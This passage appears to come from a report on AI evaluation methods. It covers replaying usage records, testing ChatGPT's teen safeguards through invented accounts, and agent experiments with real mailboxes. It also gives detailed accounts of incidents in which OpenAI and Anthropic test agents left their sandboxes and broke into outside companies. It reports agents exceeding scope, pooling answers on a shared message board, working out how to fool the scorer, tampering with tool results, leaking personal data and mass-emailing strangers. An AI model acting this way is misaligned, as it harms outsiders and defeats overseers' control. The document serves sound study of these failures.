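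AISI says simulation awareness is the main limitation of its results, and it concludes only that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation. The gap between Astra and the older models is stronger evidence than the 29.2% figure alone, although Astra may also differ from them in how readily it recognizes a simulation.

If no model misbehaves in a simulation, evaluators need to check that the simulation can produce the behaviour. In Anthropic's simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of the production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic also tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in flawed environments that encourage reward hacking, which means earning credit without doing the task as intended. That version attacked in 38% of runs. The production models' result is therefore informative, because the environment allowed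 the attack and gave at least one model enough incentive to attempt it.

Both organisations knew what to simulate because earlier incidents had affected outsiders. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests had never combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a task that couldn't be solved within the permitted scope. AISI says that past incidents are a valuable source of tests, but that finding failures no earlier model has shown remains an open problem. Rebuilding an incident can protect other outsiders, but it works best for failures testers already know about.

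### Tests built from records of real use

Incidents are rare, but a company that uses an office assistant produces ordinary records every day, and a tester can replay these in much the same way. Suppose a clerk once asked the assistant to deal with an overdue invoice. The tester cuts the record just before the assistant decided whether to pay, gives the earlier part to a new model, and notes what the model proposes without carrying it out. Repeating this with a thousand sessions gives an estimate of how the new model would handle the company's usual work.

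Tests built from real messages contain details that testers rarely think to invent, such as a clerk's abbreviations, abandoned conversations and contradictory instructions. They also include easy and risky requests in the proportions found in real use. Because people wrote the messages for real purposes, there are fewer signs of a test for the model to notice.

A replay is realistic only up to the point where the record is cut. After that, if the new model asks a question that the old one didn't, the clerk isn't there to answer. If it opens a different file, the tester needs a saved copy of the file store or has to make up a reply. Usage records therefore suit single decisions better than long tasks, and the replays of Mythos 5 suggest that some of the worst behaviour depends on a long run of earlier steps. The record also contains the old model's actions, which may influence the new one.

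Ordinary records are also a poor way to find rare failures. If a situation that could lead the assistant to overstep comes up once in 10,000 sessions, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including it. The tester can search for such situations, but the resulting sample no longer reflects normal use.

Replaying the records brings real people's data back into the test. The records expose the clerk and the suppliers just as a real mailbox would, and each replay repeats the exposure. If the new model belongs to a different developer, a company that never held the data may now receive it. The tester also has to disconnect every live tool, or the new model could send a second payment or email the supplier. Records of incidents raise the same privacy problem. Opus 4.7 downloaded the email addresses of a real company's users, so anyone replaying that part of the run has to remove the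 addresses or expose them again.

Removing names gives limited protection, as the studies of anonymised interviews showed, and it can spoil the realism that justified using the records. A message addressed to "[NAME]" about an invoice from "[COMPANY]" has obviously been processed. Invented names look more natural, but they have to match across messages, attachments and payment records, because a mismatch may confuse the model or make it more likely to treat the scenario as a test.

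A compromise is to keep the records inside the company's protected system and use them mainly to check invented sessions. The tester might write 2,000 invented sessions that match the real ones in length, topics and untidiness, then replay 200 recorded sessions for comparison. If the assistant asks for confirmation before paying in 70% of the invented sessions but only 50% of the recorded ones, the invented sessions make it look more careful than it is. The tester then needs to find out which details cause the difference before relying on the invented sessions.

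## Tests run through accounts on live services

Replaying a session can show how a model would answer an old request, but not what the rest of a commercial product would do afterwards. To see that, testers open an ordinary customer account on the real service under an invented identity. The test then involves the company's actual filters, account rules and staff. It can also reach other customers and people who don't use the service, so the tester has much less control than in a sandbox.

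### Chatbots tested through invented teenagers

Common Sense Media, a media and technology watchdog, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT this way in the summer of 2026 and described the test in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Its researchers ran a set of prompts through accounts registered to teenagers, then repeated it on accounts with ChatGPT for Teens, a mode with extra protections for users aged 13 to 17 that OpenAI launched on 18 August. They sent more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half of them before the launch.

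The set included 390 prompts about mental health. Three child psychiatrists decided beforehand that 201 of these called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor, so the answers could not influence their judgment. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies to those prompts before the launch and 23% afterwards. Referrals to a specific health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

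The new mode appears to have made referrals rarer, but the two rounds of testing took place weeks apart. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in between, and Common Sense Media acknowledges that its study can't separate the two causes. Replies also became about half as long, which may have left less room for a phone number.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) proposes running different accounts side by side to check whether social media platforms obey the EU's Digital Services Act, which restricts advertising based on profiles of minors. The auditor creates two sets of invented users who differ only in age, with one set aged 14–17 and the other 18–25. Each user spends up to an hour a day on the platform for 20 days, and the auditor counts the personalised advertisements. If the platform changes its software halfway through, the change should affect both sets.

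Suppose the ChatGPT researchers had also tested adult accounts before and after the launch, and hotline referrals on those accounts had fallen from 30% to 22%. The drop of 10 percentage points on the teenage accounts would then be only 2 points larger than the drop on the adult accounts, so most of it would probably have come from something other than the teen mode.

### What a copy of the chatbot leaves out

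Testers can send far more prompts through a model's API than through accounts. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) used APIs to produce 32,555 simulated teenage conversations with 18 chatbots. About half included an added instruction saying that the user was 13 to 17 and that safety came first. API testing is a good way to compare models, or to see how much such an instruction changes their replies.

Testing through an API is a poor way to evaluate ChatGPT for Teens, which is a set of settings, prompts, filters and interface features that OpenAI turns on for particular accounts, rather than a separate model. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that results from a copy of a product rebuilt through an API may mean little unless the auditor knows which model the product uses and what hidden instructions it receives. The auditor should also ask whether the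 product has additional filters, and test how closely the copy matches the original.

Several of the faults Common Sense Media found were outside the model. Parents can set hours during which new chats start in a tutoring mode, but a student could leave that mode by deleting a tag from the message. OpenAI says it can estimate a user's age from how they use the service, but accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen mode, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

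Some studies test a system through both accounts and the API, and readers can easily confuse the two sets of results. For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers registered three ChatGPT accounts to invented 13-year-olds. They entered 20 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders or drugs on each account, and rephrased requests that ChatGPT refused. Within two minutes of registration, two of the accounts had received advice that the researchers judged harmful. The researchers then sent the same 60 prompts through the API 20 times each, and judged 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) harmful.

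The 53% figure comes from the API tests, not the three teenage accounts. The 1,200 responses came from only 60 different prompts. The 95% confidence interval would be about 50% to 56% if all the responses were independent, but it could be as wide as 40% to 66% if ChatGPT usually gives the same kind of answer to the same prompt. The researchers chose prompts about severe harms, so neither range estimates how often an ordinary teenager would receive a harmful answer.

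### Why no alert arrived

Parents who link their account to their teenager's can receive an alert when OpenAI detects a serious risk. Common Sense Media tested what triggers these alerts by opening more than a dozen free accounts, linking each to a parent account, and posing as four invented teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all of them contained explicit disclosures, but no alerts arrived.

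The main round of crisis testing produced four alerts, all on two accounts that testers had used heavily. One account received 990 prompts over several weeks before the launch. Its two alerts came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other received 450 prompts after the launch, and its two alerts came within an hour of testing on those topics. The researchers concluded that alerts depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on how serious any one message is.

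After reviewing a draft of the study, OpenAI gave a different explanation for the missing alerts, saying that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It later added this to its help page. In the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), the company said that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active. KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) quotes Tom Siegel, who led the research, as replying that several accounts had been linked for longer than three hours and still produced no alerts.

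The accounts actually differed in at least three ways:

| | New accounts | Accounts that produced alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | None | Many prompts about crises |
| Time linked to a parent | Under three hours for some | Long enough for alerts to work |
| Subscription | Free | Paid |
| Alerts | 0 | 4 |

Any of these differences could explain the result. Siegel's reply is evidence that the linking delay isn't the whole explanation, but he didn't say how many accounts he meant by "several". If he meant five, and none produced an alert, the true alert rate for such accounts could still be as high as 45%, since at that rate five accounts would produce no alerts about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). A better test would link new accounts, wait a day, and then hold the same conversations on both free and paid subscriptions.

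Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who linked accounts in the afternoon could have gone without a warning that evening, and the help page didn't mention the delay. A test of the model alone could not have revealed this. It would also have left out the OpenAI employees who, according to Engadget, review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent. Because of that review, a live test of the alerts can take up the time of people whose job is to deal with real emergencies.

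Both organisations have a stake in the outcome. OpenAI sells the product. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that the institute behind the study takes money from companies whose products it evaluates, and Engadget names the OpenAI Foundation as one of the institute's funders. Common Sense Media also sponsored a California law on chatbot safety, and its report lists requirements of that law that ChatGPT failed. Publishing the linking time and outcome for every account would do more to settle the dispute than statements from either side.

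### New accounts and changing products

Many services adapt to how people use them, but an account opened for a test usually has no history. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, found differences between minors' and adults' accounts that were too large for labelling errors to explain. But the accounts were new, and each invented user had only one interest, whereas real teenagers have several. The paper recommends that future audits use accounts that have been open longer.

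The ChatGPT study left a similar gap. Its new accounts had no history, and the accounts that produced alerts had an unusually alarming history. Many teenagers have used ChatGPT for months for homework and games, and might then mention a crisis for the first time. Common Sense Media suspects that these teenagers are no better protected than users of new accounts, but it reports no alert test on an account like theirs.

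Building a realistic account history takes weeks, and the product may change in that time. In November 2025, the Family Online Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's earlier parental controls with a simulated teenage account and found several weaknesses. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* points out that that test cannot show how the August 2026 version performs. Testers could keep a few invented users active all year, so accounts with a history are ready when a company releases something new. They could also send the same small set of prompts every day to detect changes the company hasn't announced.

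Live accounts also limit how often a tester can repeat an experiment. Running the TikTok audit required keeping the platform from banning the accounts, paying for computers that could analyse videos as they played, and having people watch the automated users continuously. The audit covered four topics in one location for ten days.

### An attacker and a victim with the same owner

Live accounts can also test security. Suppose a company sells the office assistant as an online service, and a tester wants to know whether a hostile email can make it leak a customer's payroll. A simulated mailbox can test the model, but it may lack the vendor's own filters. Attacking a real customer would expose real salaries. The tester can instead open two accounts and attack one from the other:

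- The **victim account** has the assistant switched on, a mailbox of invented messages, and a payroll file containing a canary.
- The **attacker account** is an ordinary mail account that sends the hostile message and receives anything that leaks.

If the attack works, the salaries of people who don't exist move from one of the tester's mailboxes to the other. The test might run as follows:

1. From the victim account, ask the assistant to send the payroll file to the attacker account. As in AgentDojo, this confirms that the assistant is able to send the file at all.
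2. For comparison, replace the canary, send a harmless message from the attacker account, and give the assistant an ordinary task, such as confirming a delivery date.
3. Replace the canary again, send the hostile message, and repeat the task.
4. Search the attacker's mailbox and the victim's sent mail for the canary and for salary information in any form.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, resetting the victim account and recording the date and product version each time.

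The assistant might send the file to someone other than the attacker, so the tester needs to read the victim's sent mail as well as the attacker's mailbox, and every address in the victim's address book should belong to the tester. A live mail service can't deliver to addresses ending in .example, so the tester has to buy a domain.

Even with these precautions, the vendor receives a copy of everything in both accounts, and a serious fault could expose other customers. If the attacker account receives a salary list that lacks the canary and contains names the tester didn't invent, the list may belong to a real company. The tester should stop immediately, open nothing else, and report the fault to the vendor with only as much detail as the vendor needs to find it. Trying again to confirm the result could expose more people. The tester should write down this stop condition before the first run,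 because the excitement of a discovery could make it harder to stop.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with a similar division of roles, although the researchers ran the agent themselves instead of buying it from a vendor. Their agent, Jarvis, managed the mailbox of an invented man, Daniel Varga. The researchers filled the mailbox with made-up personal details, including a social security number, a bank account number and medical information. One of them contacted Jarvis as an outsider. Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number, but disclosed it, along with the other details, when it passed on whole emails.

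Varga was invented, so the leak of his details hurt nobody. Another agent in the same study, Doug, worked for a real researcher. When an outsider asked Doug to arrange a meeting with the researcher, it treated the request as suspicious and refused, but disclosed the researcher's private email address in the process.

### Agents with mail accounts of their own

The Jarvis test was part of a larger experiment in which Shapira and colleagues gave six agents their own email accounts and placed them on private servers of the chat service Discord. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the assistant software that Summer Yue used. Each had its own virtual machine, where it could run commands, install software and rewrite its own instructions. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers made ordinary requests of the agents and tried to make them fail.

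The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. For example, an agent called Ash gave an outsider a list of 124 emails, most unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine of them. The researchers did not estimate how often such failures happen. They were looking for failures and wrote up the most telling cases, which can prove that a weakness exists but not that it is common.

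Real services also behaved in ways that a simple simulation might have missed. One researcher emailed Ash a fictional password and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting mail, so it reset its own email setup with the researcher's approval, then said the secret was gone. But Ash had only cut off its own access to the message, which was still in the mailbox on the mail provider's website. A simulated mailbox that kept a single copy of each message would have hidden the mistake.

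The agents relied on people more than the word "autonomous" suggests. They often got stuck during setup, and scheduled tasks frequently failed to start. On 10 February, partway through the study, the team installed a new version of OpenClaw that fixed some of these problems. Observations from before and after the update therefore come from somewhat different systems. Researchers can avoid this problem more easily in a sandbox.

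The effects also spread beyond the laboratory. When its owner asked it to post a summary of its day, Ash published an account of the deleted email on Moltbook, a public social network for agents. Another agent then added Ash to a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. The researchers found out only when acquaintances outside the laboratory told them. The conversations had taken place on private chat servers, but the agent could still describe them in public.

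### Strangers who receive the mail

AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, gives agents computers, a group chat and Google accounts, and lets the public watch them pursue open-ended goals. On Christmas Day 2025, the goal was to do random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 found the email address of Rob Pike, a well-known programmer, in public records of his work and sent him six paragraphs of thanks, which made him furious. Willison (2025) examined the project's records of the incident in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*.

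He was one of many recipients. According to AI Village's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers, and two others complained. Some weeks earlier, Claude agents on the project had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained errors, and the agents had made up most of the addresses, so presumably fewer people received them.

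After the Christmas emails, Sage instructed its agents not to send unsolicited mail. Its co-creator Adam Binksmith said it should probably have done so when the agents began writing to charities. He defended giving the agents email accounts, because Sage wants to know how well they can run a shop or organise an event, and they can't do either without contacting people.

Willison accepts that the experiment is interesting. He objects that Sage let agents take up strangers' time without any human review, which would be wrong even if every email were accurate. This seems right, and if so, a more capable agent would not solve the problem. The email to Pike included a notice that an AI system had written it and that the project publishes conversations by default. But people receive such a notice only after the experiment has involved them, and they still have to work out what a reply would expose.

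Telling agents not to email strangers is also a weak control. In Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5, a reminder about scope lost much of its effect after a few turns. Removing the agents' email accounts would not be enough either, as Willison notes, because an agent with a browser could sign up for another. A stronger control would be to hold every outgoing message until a person approves it and block sites where the agent could open a new account or post in public.

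Writing rules for an agent is hard because people tend to list the harms they already have in mind. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier reproduces two emails he received in 2026 from a sender claiming to be an autonomous Claude agent. The sender said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, with rules against borrowing its operator's identity, forging documents or defeating identity checks, and claiming to be human. Nobody appears to have verified the story. If it is true, the operator thought carefully about fraud but had no rule against writing to strangers.

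### Asking for permission

A live test needs permission from more people than a sandboxed one, starting with the company that runs the service. ChatGPT's terms require users to be at least 13, but when testers registered as teenagers, OpenAI never asked them to prove their age. Easy registration does not imply permission to give false details, and a company may close any fake accounts it discovers.

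Asking first avoids this but can spoil the test. If OpenAI had known which accounts belonged to Common Sense Media, it could have watched them more closely than a real teenager's, or unintentionally treated them differently. Under the procedure in Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, researchers request information from the company before testing, go ahead whether or not it replies, and share their findings before publication. The company can correct mistakes but cannot block the assessment. In the ChatGPT study, the three-hour linking delay came to light only when the researchers shared their findings. Asking at the start how long alerts take to become active might have prevented most of the dispute without revealing any test accounts.

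Secrecy is harder to justify in a security test. An attack on one's own account can still affect the vendor's other customers, and the vendor cannot easily distinguish it from a crime. The tester should get written permission that names the accounts, dates and permitted actions, or follow the vendor's published rules for outside testers if it has any. Breaking a platform's terms and breaking computer-misuse law are separate matters. The legal risk depends on the country and on what the tester does, so a lawyer should review the plan before anyone opens an account.

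The company's permission does not cover the people its service can reach. An agent organising an event, for example, needs to write to venues, sponsors and guests. The tester can recruit volunteers for these roles and restrict outgoing mail to their addresses. Volunteers will probably answer more patiently than a busy venue manager, so the agent's success rate may be too high. The tester can reduce this problem by asking some volunteers to reply late, misunderstand the request or ignore it.

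## Incident reports: test environments that were supposed to be sealed

In July 2026, it came to light that agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into the systems of at least four outside organisations during tests. Unlike the researchers in the live tests above, who chose to put their agents and accounts among real people, these testers believed that their agents couldn't reach anyone.

A report on such an incident can show how a failure happened but not how common such failures are. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks an investigation should establish, including which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

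The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly developers search their records, and a developer that never searches will have none to report. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search that brought the total to four.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, during a test of how well two models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers. The other, an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, did most of the damage. Both ran without the filters that normally block dangerous activity. Their tasks came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to use a specified software flaw to break into a program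 and retrieve a hidden string.

Each agent worked in a container with no direct internet connection. It could install software from a package service inside OpenAI's research network, which fetched packages from public sources on the agents' behalf. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traces the problems with this service back to the spring:

- **8–13 May**: An agent in a training run needed files from the internet, tried to get out through the package service, and failed. Over the next few days, other agents with missing files began leaving requests for each other on the service, which became a message board.
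- **26 May**: Agents used a flaw in the package service to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access.
- **26–27 June**: Agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced it to the test and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages and move through the network, but advised that the run did not have to stop.
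- **4–7 July**: The agents' activity overloaded the package service, and it crashed. OpenAI then discovered the intrusion, rebuilt the service, removed the credential the agents had shared, and blocked the flaw they had used. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.
- **8–9 July**: Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.
- **10–13 July**: Agents found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and used them, along with flaws in the company's own systems, to break in. They ran code on 41 of its production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.
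- **16–20 July**: Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and realised that its own models were probably responsible. It blocked ExploitGym, cut the research containers off from the package service, and at first denied them all outbound network access.

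### A shared service as the way out

The package service had the same fault as the mirror in the earlier four-node example, because the agents could reach it and it could reach the internet. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet. The agent then got out through the package service.

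The repairs in early July fixed the flaws OpenAI knew about but left the service connected on both sides. Agents needed only one more flaw to reopen the route, and they were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

Many research workloads also used the same credential for the package service, so agents could read what others had written there and start the first message board without breaking anything. Removing the shared credential did not separate them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain that an agent with only the permissions needed to install packages could still create entries that other agents could see. The software was apparently never meant to keep its users' activity separate.

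About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in July. Each was supposed to be working alone, so the contact also undermined the test results. Suppose one agent in 50 can solve a task alone and then posts its solution. If the other 49 copy it, the tester might record 50 successes in 50 runs and conclude that the model solves the task reliably.

On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found keys that agents in an earlier test had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator rights. Deleting each sandbox after its run would not have prevented this, because the keys were stored outside the sandboxes.

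### Warnings that did not stop the test

OpenAI's staff noticed related activity on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July, before the first intrusion into Hugging Face on 11 July. On 27 June they traced the alert to the right test. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board, or understand what it meant, when the cyber tests restarted.

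OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be true, but the run continued after the June alert, which came two weeks before the breach. Faster detection would not have helped if the people on call had again judged that they didn't need to act. With a stop condition, such as "end the run if an agent communicates with another run", they would not have had to make that judgement under pressure.

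OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. That is hard to accept entirely, because OpenAI's own timeline shows that agents in unrelated training runs had exhibited milder versions of the same behaviour in May. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot.

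### Tasks with no known solution

In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model. If agents had been equally likely to discuss every task, about 22% of the tasks on the message board would have come from this group, but 93% did. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700).

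A likely explanation is that agents with broken tasks, unlike those with solvable ones, run out of permitted ways to make progress inside the sandbox. The research model rarely gave up, and to measure maximum ability, OpenAI had given some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can use. Agents with larger budgets were also more likely to join the message board. Because agents probably spend longer on tasks they can't solve, the 93% figure does not show how much of the effect came from the broken tasks themselves and how much from the extra time.

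Nobody knows exactly how many ExploitGym tasks are impossible. Its developers did not include broken tasks on purpose, but it can be hard to tell whether a software flaw can be used in an attack. Wijk and colleagues cite the developers' estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. Of the 898 tasks, that would be roughly 270 to 360, well above the 198 that no model has solved.

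If the estimate is right for OpenAI's version, models have correctly answered at least 70 tasks that have no legitimate solution. This was possible because OpenAI's scorer checked whether the hidden string was correct but not how the agent got it. Success on a task that experts consider impossible may therefore be a sign of cheating, and testers could look for such successes before anything leaves the sandbox.

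Broken tasks had also influenced the research model during training. In one, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a test website, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time, and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model. The model was also in training while the first message board was active, so it may have learned there that it could get help from other agents.

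Allowing agents to report a task as broken might have reduced the pressure to look elsewhere. In Anthropic's replays, an internal Claude model always did this soon after it found that its target had shut down. OpenAI's model might have been less ready to do so because its training had rewarded persistence.

### The effect of a production prompt and harness

OpenAI ran its research models with short, generic instructions. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its scope while working on ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and harness of a commercial product.

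This would mean the behaviour depends heavily on how testers set up the model. It would also be convenient for OpenAI, which wants to reassure its customers, and its evidence is thin. Its report does not include the actual rates or the number of runs, and it names the product as ChatGPT in one place and as Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in another. OpenAI says the rate "can" fall this far, so the figure may be the best result. And because the prompt and harness changed together, we can't tell which of them made the difference.

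OpenAI also applied its auto-review system to some of the recorded runs. The system uses a second model to check risky actions before an agent carries them out, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. It could be useful even in tests that must leave the cyber filters off, because the reviewer could block actions against outsiders and still allow attacks on the authorised target.

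The agents already had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and many of them worked for several days. A better prompt alone may not be enough for runs that long.

### What the outside investigators found

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 records of runs and a copy of the main message board. They found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

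OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The team used a language model to classify the main motive of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled about 60% as seeking information about the scorer and about 30% as seeking solutions or records of other runs. Many agents sought both, and the team did not have time to check the labels carefully.

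The agents had little need for the solutions. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), they developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. OpenAI's version of the test generated its hidden strings from a published default value, so the agents could work out the right string for any task. OpenAI had not switched on any check of how they got the string, so they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would run such a check, so they attacked a real company for clues about how to fool it.

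Answer keys are therefore only part of the problem. Even if OpenAI had kept every solution offline, its agents would still have had an incentive to learn how the scorer worked. A unique secret value for each run would have blocked the shortcut, but the agents given impossible tasks would still have had no legitimate way to succeed.

The agents mostly knew they were exceeding their task. In the samples they checked, Wijk and colleagues saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the intended task. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined in. A search of all the records found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some believed they had no way to do so.

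A few agents showed restraint. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and a third refused because this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access. It is strange that agents willing to break into a company would not email one of its users, but the exchange suggests that the models could recognise a limit when another agent asked them to consider it.

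Many agents also sacrificed their own chances to help the group. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. This does not fit the idea that each agent was only trying to raise its own score. OpenAI attributes the behavior to having trained its models to work together through an official tool, a habit they then applied where no such tool was available.

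The two reports also seem to disagree about whether the agents managed to falsify their records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered tool results in at least 96 of their records, or about 7%, all of them small, obvious tests. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use different logs from the ones the investigators received, but neither report settles this.

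OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, and the agreed questions excluded how well the safeguards worked and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the cases they note. They took no payment, but they acknowledge that wanting companies to invite investigators in future affected some of their decisions about the text. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* calls OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wants investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets.

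The team also had far too much text to read themselves, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. This is a weakness, because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that took part in the attack. In one case, an agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test, and the analysing model did not clearly describe this as deception. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the summaries of the agents' reasoning, because the team could trace messages back to the runs that produced them.

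### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests and began searching its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic groups these six runs into three incidents.

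Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but this is not the chance that Claude will attack an outsider when it can. Calculating that chance requires the number of runs in which the internet was open, which Anthropic did not publish. If 600 runs had an open connection, for example, the rate among them would be 1 in 100.

All six runs were capture-the-flag tasks in test environments belonging to Irregular, a company that builds and helps run security evaluations for AI developers. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because the two companies had misunderstood each other. The prompt also did not limit where Claude could look for the hidden string. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models did not have to bypass any barrier to get out of the test environment.

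In each incident, a detail of the fictional scenario led the model to a real system:

- **A company's name**: The fictional target had the same name as a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company and found the real one online. It obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of the company's production data.
- **A missing software package**: A document in the scenario told new employees to install a package that did not exist. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package under that name on PyPI, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.
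- **A target that did not respond**: An internal research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

A sealed network would have made all three details harmless. Repeating a test also multiplies the harm from a mistake in its design. In the four Opus 4.7 runs, one unlucky choice of name led to four intrusions into the same company.

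Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything, so testers can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that their agents stayed inside the test environment. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them only because another company's disclosure prompted it to look.

### How the three models responded

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real system, but this did not lead it to stop in any of them. In two runs, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

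Before acting, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong and could not be the intended solution. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the security of its connections. It also took the machines' 2026 date as proof that someone had staged the environment. A model's training data ends before its release, so a correct date can look wrong to it.

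The amount of work involved should also have made Mythos 5 suspicious. To publish the package, it needed an account, which required an email address, and the first email provider it tried required a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number before finding a provider that didn't require one. Anthropic believes a human contestant would probably have realised that this was no longer just an exercise.

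For most of its run, the internal research model treated the systems it reached as simulated. It later noticed that the machine it had broken into belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the task, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. Anthropic says the model should have stopped sooner.

Anthropic noted in July that the newest of the three models had behaved best, but warned against concluding much from this because the models had faced different tasks and evidence, and two of them appeared in only one run each. The September replays supported this caution. When researchers reran the part of the record where the internal model had stopped, it rarely stopped again, so its original decision may have been mostly luck.

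### Several incidents, one supplier

Anthropic's larger search found another incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* counts seven runs across the four incidents, all in security tests that the same outside partner built. Irregular also began its own investigation in July.

The Next Web concludes that the problem lies in the supply chain for evaluations, not in four independent model failures. Over the summer it reported on breaches involving three laboratories and one vendor, and it also mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test. If one supplier serves several developers, a single misunderstanding about network access can affect all of them.

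The cluster is stronger evidence of a problem with the supplier if the supplier ran a smaller share of the tests. If each of Anthropic's four incidents had been equally likely to happen in any test, a supplier that ran 90% of the tests would have had all four about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), while one that ran 25% would have had all four about 0.4% of the time (0.25⁴). Without a figure for that share, the cluster is a good reason to examine the supplier, but not proof that its tests were worse than others.

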